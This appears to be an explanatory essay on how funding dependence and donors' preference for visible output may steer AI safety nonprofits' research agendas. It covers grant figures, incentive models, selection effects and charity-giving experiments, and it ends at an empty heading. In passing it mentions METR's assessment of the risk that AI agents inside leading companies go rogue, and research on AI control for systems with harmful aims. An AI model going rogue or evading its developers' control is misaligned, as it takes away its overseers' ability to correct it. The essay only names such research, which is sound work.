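# How dependence on donors and public attention affects the research of AI safety nonprofits

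## Who pays AI safety nonprofits, and what do the payers see?

AI safety nonprofits are charities, research institutes and advocacy groups that try to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including human extinction. They are funded mostly by gifts and grants. Donors can seldom check whether the work has made a catastrophe less likely, so they judge it partly by what they can see, such as papers, reports, briefings and press coverage. Dependence on donors could therefore draw research towards work that is easy to show them. That may also be the right work, since a warning is useful only if it reaches someone.

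These organisations do roughly four kinds of work, and many do several. Redwood Research does technical research, for instance on AI control, meaning methods for using an AI system safely even if it has harmful aims. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) evaluates models. Its staff measure what AI agents can do on a computer and study whether developers are on track to lose control of them. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy is a think tank that works on AI standards and international governance. The fourth kind is public communication. In 2023, for example, the Center for AI Safety issued a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of the top AI companies and hundreds of professors signed it. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff count it among three events of that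 period that set off major news cycles.

### Where the money comes from

Grantmakers are organisations that professionally decide where donated money goes. The largest in AI safety by far is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures.

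Coefficient funds global health and farm animal welfare as well as AI. Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, put its total giving in 2025 at over $1 billion, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), published by a platform that itself makes grants, puts the AI share at $409 million, about two-fifths of the total, based on the public grant lists of two Coefficient funds. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $351 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and supporting the institutions of a young field), up from $168 million in 2024, and projects over $1 billion for 2026.

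The 2026 totals are hard to reconcile. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Coefficient is on track to give away $2 billion this year, and TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that about half of that goes to global health charities. The rest is too little to cover both over $1 billion for AI and the $150 million that Coefficient reports for biosecurity. Some of the figures are probably multi-year commitments, while others are payments within a single year.

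Coefficient finds most of its grants through its own research. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a recruiting post by one of its grantmakers, lists what the AI teams fund: proposals that come in, often after "some creative steering and reshaping by the investigator"; renewals, with special effort to expand the best performers; and new organisations that Coefficient thinks up and then finds a founder for. A typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the investigator. In an interview for Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Tuna said the method is to hire grantmakers with deep expertise and trust their judgement, and admitted that this means constantly making decisions "you can't fully defend yet".

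Manifund's table covers thirteen funders. Condensed, and in millions of dollars for AI safety, it looks like this:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Seven smaller funders | 32 | 138 |
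| Sum | 566 | 1,852 |

On these numbers, Coefficient supplied about 72% of the money in 2025 and will supply about 54% in 2026. Both shares are uncertain because many entries are best guesses and some money is counted twice as it passes from one funder to another. Much of the expected fall also depends on the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. As of 1 November 2026, the foundation had not published a list of its AI grants or offered safety groups a way to apply. If the foundation is excluded, Coefficient's share for 2026 is about 62%.

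Some funders also draw on the same donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund long distributed only the investor Jaan Tallinn's money, but Moskovitz joined as a second funder in 2026 and is paying $29 million of the $63 million in that year's main round. The fund appoints part-time recommenders to evaluate the applicants in each round. The 115 grants in the main 2026 round average about $550,000, compared with roughly $1.8 million for the 232 Coefficient grants that Manifund counted in 2025. Since 2025, some of the fund's awards have been matching pledges, which pay out only as other donors give, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*.

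Wealthy individuals give directly or through advisers such as Longview, which offers its advisory service to people who donate at least $1 million a year. There may soon be more such donors, since Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Direct gifts can be small compared with Coefficient's grants. *Funders*, the research group Epoch AI's list of donations of $70,000 or more, includes five individuals who gave between $100,000 and $600,000. Coefficient's grants since 2022 make up about $47.8 million of the roughly $50 million on the list. Other groups have a broader mix of funders. METR's supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), several foundations, people from the trading firm Jane Street and the UK's AI Security Institute. The concentration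 of funding across the field therefore doesn't reliably show how dependent any one organisation is.

Small donors matter most at the end of the year. *Nonprofits emphasize small gifts' value* (Pollard, 2026) cites data on more than 7,500 US nonprofits, which took in over a third of their annual revenue in the last three months. Those figures cover charities in general, and a group with a multi-year grant from Coefficient presumably depends much less on the season. Even so, on 25 November 2026, *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026) asked for money for grassroots groups and called them very underfunded compared with the rest of the field. Six days later, *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz, 2026) published a letter in which Balsa Research, a small policy group that works mainly on subjects other than AI, sought $650,000. Balsa had hired an analyst in Washington, which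 according to the letter led to more research and more "visibility and outreach in D.C."

Some nonprofits also sell their work. Epoch AI developed a mathematics benchmark (a standard test for AI models) with OpenAI, evaluated models for Google DeepMind, and has advised the EU AI Office and investment firms. It tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants do, and it prioritizes projects whose results it can publish. METR is stricter. It has a small contract with the EU AI Office, but it takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. It does use large amounts of free access to the companies' models.

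### How far up the ladder each payer can see

An environmental group can measure water quality or carbon dioxide emissions before and after a campaign. Campos and Schiff explain that AI safety groups have no comparable measure because the catastrophes they work to prevent are rare or have never happened, and an extinction can happen only once. This leaves almost no record of successes and failures to learn from. If no catastrophe comes, nobody can tell which effort, if any, prevented it. A grant's effect also depends on what would have happened without it. If ten other teams are working on a grantee's problem, they might have found her result without her, in which case the grant achieved much less than her publications suggest.

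Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI is the case people in the field argue over. Some hold that it helped OpenAI speed up dangerous technology. Others answer that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have bought some influence over OpenAI's attention to safety. What OpenAI did afterward is public, but it doesn't settle the argument because nobody knows what would have happened without the grant.

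Evaluators of charities often handle such problems with a logic model, a diagram of the steps from effort to result. For AI safety, the steps are activity, output, outcome and reduced risk. When METR tests an AI agent, the testing is the activity and the published report is the output. METR also prototyped an approach in which developers scale up their safeguards as their models become more capable. Many developers have since adopted policies built on the idea, which is an outcome. Risk is reduced if those policies have made a disaster less likely, but there is no tool for measuring that. An organisation's theory of change is its account of how it expects its activities to reduce risk.

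| Payer | How it chooses | What it can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Own research, private contact with grantees | Activity, output, some outcomes |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Recommenders who evaluate applications | Activity as applicants describe it, output, a few outcomes |
| Wealthy individuals | Own judgement or an adviser's | Output, and more if they or the adviser know the field |
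| Small donors | Appeals, reputation, news | Output that the organisation chooses to show |
| Contract clients | Whether they need the product | Output in detail, and its effect on their own decisions |

The right-hand column is inferred from how each payer works. Coefficient's entry is based on the recruiting post, which lists the organisation's advantages, including a decade of observing what its grants did and access to private information about what grantees achieved. Small donors mostly see what a nonprofit chooses to show them. METR's *Why donate?* presents published work: a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents inside the leading companies go rogue, a controlled trial of whether AI tools speed up programmers, and research that METR describes as central to forecasts of AI's effects. That last description is a claim about an outcome, which most readers of the page cannot check.

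No payer can see how much a grant reduces risk, so even experts rely on indirect evidence. Coefficient describes the dollars it moves as "a proxy" for how many good opportunities it is finding. In *Regranting in 2026*, an appeal for its own programme, Manifund used another funder's decision as evidence that its early grants had worked. It had given $143,000 in 2023 to start a research group called Timaeus, which later merged with Resolution, a new alignment research organisation that won $160 million from Coefficient. This is some evidence that Manifund chose well, because Coefficient's staff will have looked at the group carefully before approving their largest AI safety grant, but it reflects their opinion of the group's promise and doesn't measure risk.

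### From payment to research agenda

An output's **visibility** is how much attention it gets from people outside the project, such as donors, journalists and policymakers. Its **legibility** is how easily an outsider can understand it and judge its worth. An output can have one without the other. Epoch AI sometimes advises governments on sensitive topics without publishing the result. This work is legible to the officials who receive it but has no visibility, because nobody else hears of it. The Center for AI Safety's statement had more visibility than almost anything else in the field, but its worth is hard to judge because an open letter for a pause in AI development and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's resignation from Google were also moving opinion in the same months. An expert grantmaker may reward legibility and care little about headlines, whereas a small donor may not learn that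 an organisation exists until it makes headlines.

**Agenda drift** occurs when an organisation or field changes what it works on because of what gets rewarded, not because its view of what matters has changed. It can happen in two ways.

**Adaptation** is when an existing organisation changes its work to suit its funders. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a possible case. It estimates that about 86% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $34.3 million in 2025 went to AI, and reports that many earlier grantees had turned mainly or wholly to AI within a year or two. They may have done so to get funding. But AI also advanced a great deal in that time, and it would not be drift if a group moved because it had honestly changed its mind.

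**Selection** occurs when funders keep some kinds of organisation alive and let others close, without any organisation changing. Coefficient expects to keep declining many proposals, including good ones, while it gives Epoch AI $68 million over three years, more than double its support over the previous four years. If a dominant funder expands one kind of group year after year, the field's agenda shifts even though every researcher carries on as before. Whether this is drift depends on whether the funder was responding to the work's value or its visibility.

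The worry about donors therefore rests on three claims, and evidence can count for or against each one separately:

1. *Payers reward what they can see.* If this is true, then of two groups that do equally good work, the one whose work gets more attention or is easier to judge should raise more money.
2. *Organisations respond.* Groups should change their subjects or their formats when the rewards change, or else the groups that happen to fit should grow while the rest shrink.
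3. *The response displaces more valuable work.* Somewhere there should be research that would have reduced risk more and that nobody is doing, or that fewer people are doing, because it shows badly.

The claim about displacement is the hardest to test, because it compares two pieces of work at the one level nobody can observe. It also cannot be assumed, because some funders want visible work. One of the three aims Tuna named for Coefficient's AI safety giving is to make it easier to see what the most advanced systems can do, by paying for evaluations and for journalism that informs the public. Where that is the aim, attention is part of how the grants are meant to work, and a nonprofit that moves towards more visible work may be getting better at its job.

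## Why would paying for visible work change what gets researched?

A similar problem arose when reformers proposed paying American teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but critics expected them to drill the basic skills on the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests didn't measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, built a model in which the critics can be right even if the tests are perfectly accurate and the teachers care about their students.

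The model belongs to a branch of economics that studies how a payer can get good work from someone whose effort is hard to observe. In earlier models, the worker usually had one task, so the main question was how hard the worker would try. When there are several tasks, rewarding one can also draw attention away from the others. Donors and research nonprofits are in a similar position, except that researchers are rewarded for visible work indirectly, through a better chance of getting another grant or a larger one.

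Some payers may reward visibility and others legibility, and the two can go together. Dai (2025) argues in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* that problems policymakers find illegible are more likely to be illegible to funders too, and therefore neglected. The example below is about visibility, but the algebra would be the same for legibility.

### Two kinds of work, one of them rewarded

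Suppose the staff of a nonprofit divide their effort between visible work, a₁, and hidden work, a₂. The visible work might be a demonstration, meaning an experiment that shows a non-specialist audience that an AI system can do something dangerous. The hidden work might be a year spent on a theoretical problem that only a few specialists follow. Staff care about each kind with strength m, so a unit of either is worth m to them before anyone pays extra. Visible work also brings an extra reward, b. The cost of all this effort to the staff is

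½(a₁² + a₂²) + k·a₁·a₂

The squared terms make each extra unit of effort more tiring than the one before. The last term makes effort on one task more tiring as effort on the other increases, since both use the same people and hours. The number k sets the strength of this effect.

Staff keep adding visible work until one more unit costs them as much as it brings. That unit costs a₁ + k·a₂ and brings m + b. One more unit of hidden work costs a₂ + k·a₁ and brings only m. The staff's best choice therefore satisfies two equations:

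a₁ + k·a₂ = m + b

a₂ + k·a₁ = m

Rearranging the second equation gives a₂ = m − k·a₁, and substituting that into the first gives a₁ = (m(1 − k) + b) / (1 − k²). With the invented values m = 3 and k = 0.5, visible effort is (1.5 + b) / 0.75, and hidden effort is 3 minus half of visible effort. The last three columns of the table show the total value of the output, counting a unit of visible work as 1 and a unit of hidden work as 1, 2 or 3.

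| Reward b | Visible effort | Hidden effort | Value if hidden = 1 | Value if hidden = 2 | Value if hidden = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

At a reward of 3, the staff do no hidden work, although they care about it as much as they did at the start. More dedicated staff would do more hidden work, but the same reward would reduce it by the same amount. If m is 6 instead of 3, they start with four units of hidden work, and a reward of 1.5 still reduces that by one.

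Whether any of this is bad depends on the last three columns. Each extra unit of visible work displaces k units of hidden work, here half a unit, so the total value of the work rises only if a unit of visible work is worth more than k times a unit of hidden work. With k at 0.5, the shift toward visible work is harmful only if a unit of hidden work is worth more than twice as much as a unit of visible work. With k at 0.8, the hidden unit would need to be worth only more than 1.25 times as much. People who disagree about publicity may therefore agree entirely about how researchers respond to money but disagree about what the research is worth.

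Holmstrom and Milgrom also account for the burden of extra effort on workers. In this example, their formula sets the best reward for a visible unit at its value to the payer minus k times the value of a hidden unit, provided the payer can measure visible work exactly. If that figure is below zero, the payer would do best to discourage visible work. If it is above zero but the measure is noisy, the best reward is smaller, because it would expose staff to risk from things outside their control. Press coverage is a very noisy measure, since a good report can go unnoticed on a busy news day.

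The visible work in the table is real work, but people can also look better without doing better work. Holmstrom and Milgrom recount that in 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught giving her geography students the answers to statewide tests in the hope of raising her performance rating. Goodhart's law is the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If donors treat press coverage as a sign of good research, and nonprofits learn to get coverage without doing better research, coverage will become a less reliable sign of good research.

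### When the two kinds of work help each other

Visible work displaces hidden work in the table because k is positive. If k were zero, hidden effort would stay at 3 whatever the reward. If k were −0.5, so that each kind of work made the other easier, raising the reward from 0 to 1.5 would lift hidden effort from 6 to 7. This could happen if a team built software for a demonstration and then reused it in less visible research. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the case for rewarding the measured task is stronger when the tasks support each other like this.

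Publicity can also bring in money for more staff, which the example leaves out. Suppose a reward of 1.5 brings in enough to double the number of researchers. Each does half as much hidden work as before, so the organisation's total hidden work is the same as at the start, while its visible work is four times as large. A falling share of hidden research is therefore weak evidence of displacement. A better test is whether the amount of hidden research fell, or stayed below what the same money could have bought.

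How much funders reward visible work is also uncertain. A commenter on the online thread *Dan Braun's Shortform*, who writes about Coefficient's grants as an insider, estimates that "more ambitious" research receives $40 million a year, under one possible definition. The commenter treats this as a rough limit on how strongly funders could be drawing researchers away from such work. Some ambitious work is visible, so the figure is only loosely relevant here, but it suggests that researchers who choose hard problems can still get funding.

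Much of Holmstrom and Milgrom's paper deals with a harsher case, in which workers don't mind which task gets their time. Even a small reward for the measured task then draws all of their effort to it. In their example, a homeowner can easily check whether a building contractor finished on time, but courtesy and attention to detail are hard to write into a contract. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, the best contract pays a flat fee with no bonus for speed. The flat fee works because people will willingly do some work without a bonus and will follow the payer's wishes about how to divide it between tasks.

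A grant avoids rewarding visible work when neither its size nor its renewal depends on visible output. Letting the recipient decide how to spend the money isn't enough, because the grant still rewards visible work if the funder decides each year whether to renew it based on press coverage.

Another remedy in the paper is to give the measurable tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the unmeasurable tasks to another. A nonprofit could do this by separating its communications staff from its researchers, and a funder could support separate organisations for each kind of work. But an organisation that does only hidden work has little to show when its grant runs out.

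### How a field changes when nobody in it does

In *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) explain why weak research methods can persist even if no scientist cheats or thinks about incentives. Laboratories that publish more place more of their students in research jobs, and the students take the laboratory's habits with them. Methods that help a laboratory publish more therefore spread, even if they are weak.

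This kind of selection requires that practices vary, that the differences affect which groups survive, and that newcomers adopt the survivors' practices. AI safety nonprofits plausibly meet all three conditions. Some are much more visible than others, most would close if their grants stopped, and people who start new groups may copy the ones where they trained.

Suppose funders support ten visible projects and ten hidden ones, and each year they renew 80% of the visible projects and 50% of the hidden ones. After one year, eight visible and five hidden projects remain. After three years, an average of about 5.1 visible and 1.3 hidden projects remain. The share of projects that are visible has risen from half to about 80%, though no project has changed its work.

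The portfolio has also shrunk from twenty projects to about six. Real funders start new projects as well, and the visible share then depends heavily on which kind they start. Suppose a funder replaces every project that closes. If the new projects have the same mix as the surviving ones, the visible share again reaches 80% in three years and continues towards 100%. If half of the new projects are always hidden work, the visible share is about 66% after three years and levels off near 71%. A funder who often fails to renew hidden projects can therefore sustain a good deal of hidden work by continually starting more, but few of those projects will last long enough to finish slow research.

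The shift towards visible work is agenda drift only if funders are less likely to renew a less visible project of equal worth. Funders may instead be renewing visible projects more often because those projects achieve more.

*The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024) makes the selection argument about AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. In Wentworth's example, two new researchers each spend a few months on a problem. Alice works on how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows, comes to understand why that is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides for a judge. He produces small but tangible results, so he keeps going and funders keep paying him. Wentworth thinks that Bob's results do nothing for humanity's survival, and that when this happens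 across a whole field, most people end up working on what is easy, whether or not it is valuable.

Wentworth grants that the easy problems could also be the right ones. A later reviewer of the essay goes further, arguing that much of what Wentworth complains about is correct prioritisation by tractability, meaning how much progress a researcher can expect to make. The reviewer also cites a point from the comments that most work in many fields is poor, partly because of bad incentives, but a few people do good work anyway. If so, the most important research could continue even if the average project moved far toward easier problems.

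In the main version of Alice's story, donors don't explain why she leaves. She can see for herself that she has made no progress, and no funder has turned her down. Wentworth also offers another explanation that doesn't involve funders. A third researcher, Carol, glimpses the core of a hard problem, sees no way into it, turns to something easier within seconds, and comes up with reasons afterwards. Hidden work could decline in this way even in a field with unlimited money and no reporting requirements.

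### Relying on one payer

The renewal arithmetic treats funders as a single body, but a group that loses one grant may find another. Resource dependence theory, which Pfeffer and Salancik (1978) set out in *The External Control of Organizations*, addresses how much that matters. They took their idea of power from the sociologist Richard Emerson. *More than a Metaphor* (Wry, Cobb and Aldrich, 2013) describes the idea this way: one party has power over another if it controls resources that the other values and cannot get elsewhere.

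AcaWiki's summary of *The external control of organizations* lists several sources of dependence, including how important a resource is, how few parties control it and how freely they can decide who gets it. Coefficient's grants score high on all three for many AI safety groups. A grant's share of a budget is only a rough guide to its importance, though. *Resource Dependence Theory* (Nienhüser, 2008) explains that a resource is critical if the organisation couldn't function without it, even if it makes up a small part of the total. A modest gift that covers the rent could be critical to a group whose other donors pay only for projects. Savings weaken dependence, because a group with a long **runway**, meaning enough money to operate for a long time without new funding, can risk disappointing a funder.

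The theory is about how strongly a payer can influence a group's research, and the direction of that influence depends on what the payer wants. If Coefficient's grantmakers prefer careful technical work to headlines, a group that depends on them should do more of it. Epoch AI should be more responsive to Coefficient, which supplied nearly all the money on Epoch's list of larger donations, than METR is to any one of its many donors. But Epoch's clients give it some alternatives to Coefficient's money. Groups can also influence Coefficient, because a funder that large needs organisations that can use its money well, and there may be few of them.

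METR's refusal of money from AI companies makes sense in these terms, because it gives the companies one less source of leverage. It also makes METR rely more on its other funders. The companies still have some influence, because METR would have trouble replacing its free access to their models.

Organisations don't always do what a powerful payer wants. Nienhüser describes other options from Pfeffer and Salancik's book, including finding new sources of income, controlling what the payer learns and creating the illusion that a demand has already been met. A nonprofit could describe its existing research in the terms a funder currently favours without changing the research. New wording in grant applications or on a website is poor evidence that the research has changed. An organisation that does comply is likely to face further demands from the same payer. A payer can also influence who leads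 an organisation, which may then change direction even though nobody who works there has changed their mind.

Other scholars have cited the theory far more often than they have tested it. Wry and colleagues examined 1,772 articles in 29 journals that cited the book and found that 1,442 mentioned it without engaging with its ideas, while only 88 tested its arguments. Overall, those tests supported the theory well, though results on company boards were more mixed. Pfeffer and Salancik's own studies found that the more business Israeli managers and American defence contractors did with their governments, the more willing they were to go along with those governments' aims. These findings are correlations among firms, and a charity's donors may behave differently from a government buyer.

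Nienhüser criticises Pfeffer and Salancik's theory for listing ways to respond to pressure without working out when an organisation will choose each one. This makes it easy to fit the theory to any single case afterwards, since obeying a main funder can be explained as dependence and resisting one as an attempt to escape dependence. Comparing many groups tests the theory more fairly.

### Telling the explanations apart

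A nonprofit that used to publish technical papers may now spend much of its time on demonstrations and briefings because donors rewarded the change, or because its leaders came to believe that publicity works. After the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, for instance, they could reasonably have concluded that a public warning does more good than another paper. In that case, they would have made the same change even if donors hadn't rewarded it.

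The explanations lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | What to expect if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | Groups change their work after the rewards change, and change back if the rewards disappear | Groups shift before the rewards do, or carry on after the rewards fall |
| Selection | Groups keep doing the same work, but those that do hidden work close sooner or stay small | Most of the change in the field comes from existing groups that switch |
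| Dependence on one payer | Groups with one main payer and a short runway move furthest, towards what that payer wants | Groups with savings or many payers move just as far |
| Change of belief | Groups with secure funding shift too, and some accept publicity that costs them donations | Only groups that need money shift |
| Tractability | Researchers move to problems where new tools or models make progress possible | Researchers leave hidden problems on which they were making good progress |

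Several of these could be true at once. Dependence on one payer is best seen as a claim about which groups adapt most, so evidence for it is also evidence for adaptation. Studies of charities and scientists have tested some of these expectations, but a trend by itself usually fits more than one row. For example, *More Papers, Not More Output* (Leibel, 2026) shows that young scientists now appear on more papers because they work in larger teams, while their output is flat or falling when credit is divided among coauthors. Without that finding, their longer publication lists would look like a response to pressure to publish.

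The timing of a change in research can help show whether money or belief caused it, but it can also mislead. A group may change its work before a grant arrives because it hopes to win the grant. A new AI model can also change leaders' beliefs, donors' priorities and the experiments that are possible, all in the same month. Looking at groups with secure funding is an imperfect test too, because a group with three years of savings still has to raise money in the fourth. Publicity that drives donors away is better evidence that a group is acting on its beliefs, because the hope of pleasing those donors can't explain it.

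Asking leaders why they changed course can help reveal adaptation, if they answer frankly, but is much less useful for detecting selection. Suppose half of all directors believe in publicity, half doubt it, and funders mostly renew the believers' grants. A few years later, nearly every director still in the field will say, truthfully, that they chose publicity on its merits. To detect the selection, an interviewer would need to find the directors whose organisations closed.

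## Do charity donors reward results they can see?

All of these mechanisms depend on funders rewarding what they can see. Most of the evidence on whether donors do this comes from ordinary charities, such as relief agencies and school projects. It covers three reasons donors might favour a charity: its overhead is low, it has evidence that its programmes work, or its cause is in the news. These are easy to confuse, but a charity can do well on one and badly on the others.

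### Low overhead

Overhead is what a charity spends on administration and fundraising rather than programmes. Uri Gneezy, Elizabeth Keenan and Ayelet Gneezy published two experiments on overhead in 2014, and Uri Gneezy describes the field experiment in Behavioral Scientist's *The Psychology of Overhead Aversion*. An education foundation wrote to 40,000 Americans who had donated to similar causes in the previous five years, asking for help with a new programme that would cost $20,000. The researchers randomly divided them into four groups of 10,000. One group received only the request. The other three also learned that a private donor had already given $10,000. One letter said the money would go towards the project, another said it would match new gifts dollar for dollar, and the third said it would cover all the overhead, so that every new dollar would go to the programme.

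The overhead-free offer raised the most money, mainly because more people gave. Science's *Simple tweak could nearly double the amount you give to charity* reports that the offer made people almost twice as likely to donate and raised 75% more money. The foundation's costs and the private donor's $10,000 were the same in all three versions, so people weren't rewarding a more efficient charity. Gneezy concludes that donors also care about how a gift makes them feel, and that they feel better if someone else covers the overhead.

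Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, reran the laboratory experiment from the same paper with 427 people, whose average age was 20. FORRT's *Avoiding overhead aversion in charity*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists the replication as successful. Camerer and colleagues confirmed only 13 of the 21 experiments they repeated, and the effects averaged about half their original size. They left out field experiments because of the cost, so their work doesn't directly test the experiment with 40,000 letters. Evidence from people who aren't students is more mixed, as some of them still give less to a charity with high overhead after learning that another donor has covered the overhead.

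Donors avoid overhead even when it has nothing to do with how well a charity is run. IZA World of Labor's *Are overhead costs a good guide for charitable giving?* describes a website where school teachers posted very similar requests for money. The website added costs unrelated to a project's quality, but donors were less likely to support a project when those costs were higher relative to the amount requested.

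Donors may only dislike overhead above a certain level. *How High Is Too High?* reports a survey experiment in which participants considered a nonprofit with overhead of 5%, 20%, 35% or 50%. Gifts to human service charities fell substantially at 35%, but gifts to health care charities held up until 50%. A charity already well below such a level may gain little by cutting overhead further.

Hung, Lu and Hung (2025), in *Are Donors Sensitive to the Price of Giving?*, combined 386 estimates from 52 studies to see how much this matters overall. They used a measure called the price of giving, which is what a donor gives up to provide one more dollar of a charity's programmes:

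price = (1 − T) / (1 − (A + F))

The price of giving is the amount a donor must give up for $1 to reach a charity's programs. It depends on the donor's marginal income tax rate and the shares of the charity's spending that go to administration and fundraising. Leaving tax aside, the price is $1.25 for a charity with 20% overhead. If overhead rises to about 27%, the price rises by a tenth. On average, donations are about 7% lower when the price is a tenth higher.

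But the average correlation between price and donations is only −0.09, so price explains very little of why some charities raise more than others. Causation may also run the other way, because the overhead share rises when donations fall and rent stays the same. Hung and colleagues found similar results in studies with more advanced statistical methods, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it. They also found a stronger relationship in more recent data, perhaps because donors can now look up a charity's finances online.

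### Overhead as the easy thing to judge

Donors might look at overhead because they care about it, or because it is the only figure they know how to interpret. Caviola, Faulmüller and colleagues (2014) tried to separate these explanations in *The evaluability bias in charitable giving*. They define evaluability bias as giving an attribute more weight because it is easy to evaluate. In a well-known example, people who see only one music dictionary will pay more for a clean copy with 10,000 entries than for a torn copy with 20,000, because they don't know whether 10,000 is a lot, but people who see both will pay more for the torn one.

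Caviola and colleagues asked 94 Americans, recruited online, how much they would hypothetically give to a charity. One charity spent $600 of every $1,000 on administration and saved five lives with the rest. The other had lower overhead but saved fewer than half as many lives. People who saw only the more effective charity offered an average of $156, while those who saw only the other offered $254. People who saw both offered an average of $310 to the more effective charity and $102 to the other.

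A second experiment, with 201 people, varied the overhead of the effective charity. Three charities saved five lives per $1,000, and each appeared either alone or beside a fourth, D, which saved two:

| Charity | Overhead | Lives saved per $1,000 | Average gift when shown alone | Average gift when shown with D | Average gift to D in that pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 5 | $284 | $358 | $60 |
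| B | 30% | 5 | $192 | $294 | $143 |
| C | 90% | 5 | $117 | $241 | $161 |
| D | 5% | 2 | $316 | – | – |

People who saw only one charity gave about as much to D as to A, although A saved more than twice as many lives. People who could compare the charities favoured the one that saved more, but their preference weakened as its overhead rose. At 90% overhead, the difference was no longer statistically significant by the usual standard. People therefore seem to dislike overhead for its own sake, as well as relying on it when they cannot judge a charity's results.

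Participants in these experiments gave no real money, and each group in the second one had only about 29 people. None of the charities had any publicity, so participants were rewarding legibility. The reversal looks fairly solid, since Spiteri (2022), in *Does the evaluability bias hold when giving to animal charities?*, replicated the first experiment and extended it to animal charities.

### The nonprofit starvation cycle

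A preference for low overhead can also make itself stronger. Gregory and Howard (2009), in *The Nonprofit Starvation Cycle*, describe how, based on four national youth charities, interviews with nonprofit leaders and funders, and earlier surveys:

1. Funders expect charities to cost less to run than they really do. None of the four charities' government contracts allowed more than 15% for indirect costs.
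2. Charities feel pressure to meet these expectations. In one survey, 36% felt it from government agencies, 30% from donors and 24% from foundations.
3. Charities spend too little on computers, training and management, and they also report less than they spend. The four youth charities reported overhead of 13% to 22%, but their real figures were 17% to 35%.
4. Funders see the low reported figures, take them as normal and expect other charities to match them.

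A single charity would find it hard to stop understating its costs, because it would look wasteful beside others that still do. The finance chief of one of the four charities complained that a peer counted 70% of its finance director's time as programme work.

The cycle can also leave donors with less evidence of results. Gregory and Howard describe a youth network whose programme staff spent a quarter of their time collecting data by hand because its systems were so poor. A foundation manager told them that many funders want strong outcome data before giving the general support that could pay for better systems. A funder who insists on low overhead may therefore prevent a charity from learning whether its work succeeds.

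Evidence from four charities and a set of interviews can show that each step happens, but not how much donors contribute to the underspending. Gregory and Howard also drew on their consulting work for nonprofits, and organisations that hire consultants may have worse management problems than most.

### Evidence of results

In *The Effect of Effectiveness*, Karlan and Wood (2017) tested whether people give more when a charity shows them good evidence. They worked with Freedom from Hunger, which combined small loans with services such as business and health training. The charity could report a randomised trial in Peru in which women offered training with their loans earned 16% higher profits.

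The experiment covered 21,643 recent donors and two mailings, in June 2007 and October 2008, according to J-PAL's *Donor Response to Aid Effectiveness in a Direct Mail Fundraising Experiment*. Some donors received a page about one of the people the charity had helped. Others received the same page with a different last paragraph, which reported that researchers had rigorously measured the programme's effects. The second mailing also said the researchers were from Yale.

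On average, the evidence made no difference to how many people gave or how much. But donors who had previously given $100 or more became more likely to give, and they gave $12.98 (about 14%) more than the comparison group's average of $92.17. Donors who had given less than $100 became less likely to give, by 1.4 percentage points from a base of 27.5%, so the charity lost about one in twenty of the small donors who would otherwise have given.

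Karlan and Wood think there are two kinds of donor. Altruists want to do good and respond to news that a charity is effective, while "warm glow" donors enjoy the act of giving and may lose that feeling when a letter turns analytical. The size of past gifts is a rough way to tell them apart, since a poor altruist may give $20. The difference between donors above and below the $100 line is also weaker evidence than an average effect would be, because researchers who find nothing overall can often find a difference if they compare enough groups. The study's registry entry dates from 2017, nine years after the second mailing, so it can't show that the researchers chose the $100 line in advance.

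Small donors may also have given less because the new paragraph weakened the letter's story, not because they disliked evidence. *The effect of effectiveness information on charitable giving*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces parts of the letters. In the ordinary version, the paragraph told readers that women like Rita, a client with five hungry children, were ready to end hunger in their own families. The other version described research methods instead. However, it is uncertain whether individual stories increase giving. *Most efficient message framing to promote charitable giving*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that a 2023 study failed to replicate the finding that donors give more to help one identifiable victim.

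Every letter in Karlan and Wood's experiment asked for money for the same charity, so they measured what a charity gains by advertising its evidence. They didn't test whether donors move their money from charities with weak evidence to those with strong evidence, which matters more for what work gets done.

### Media attention

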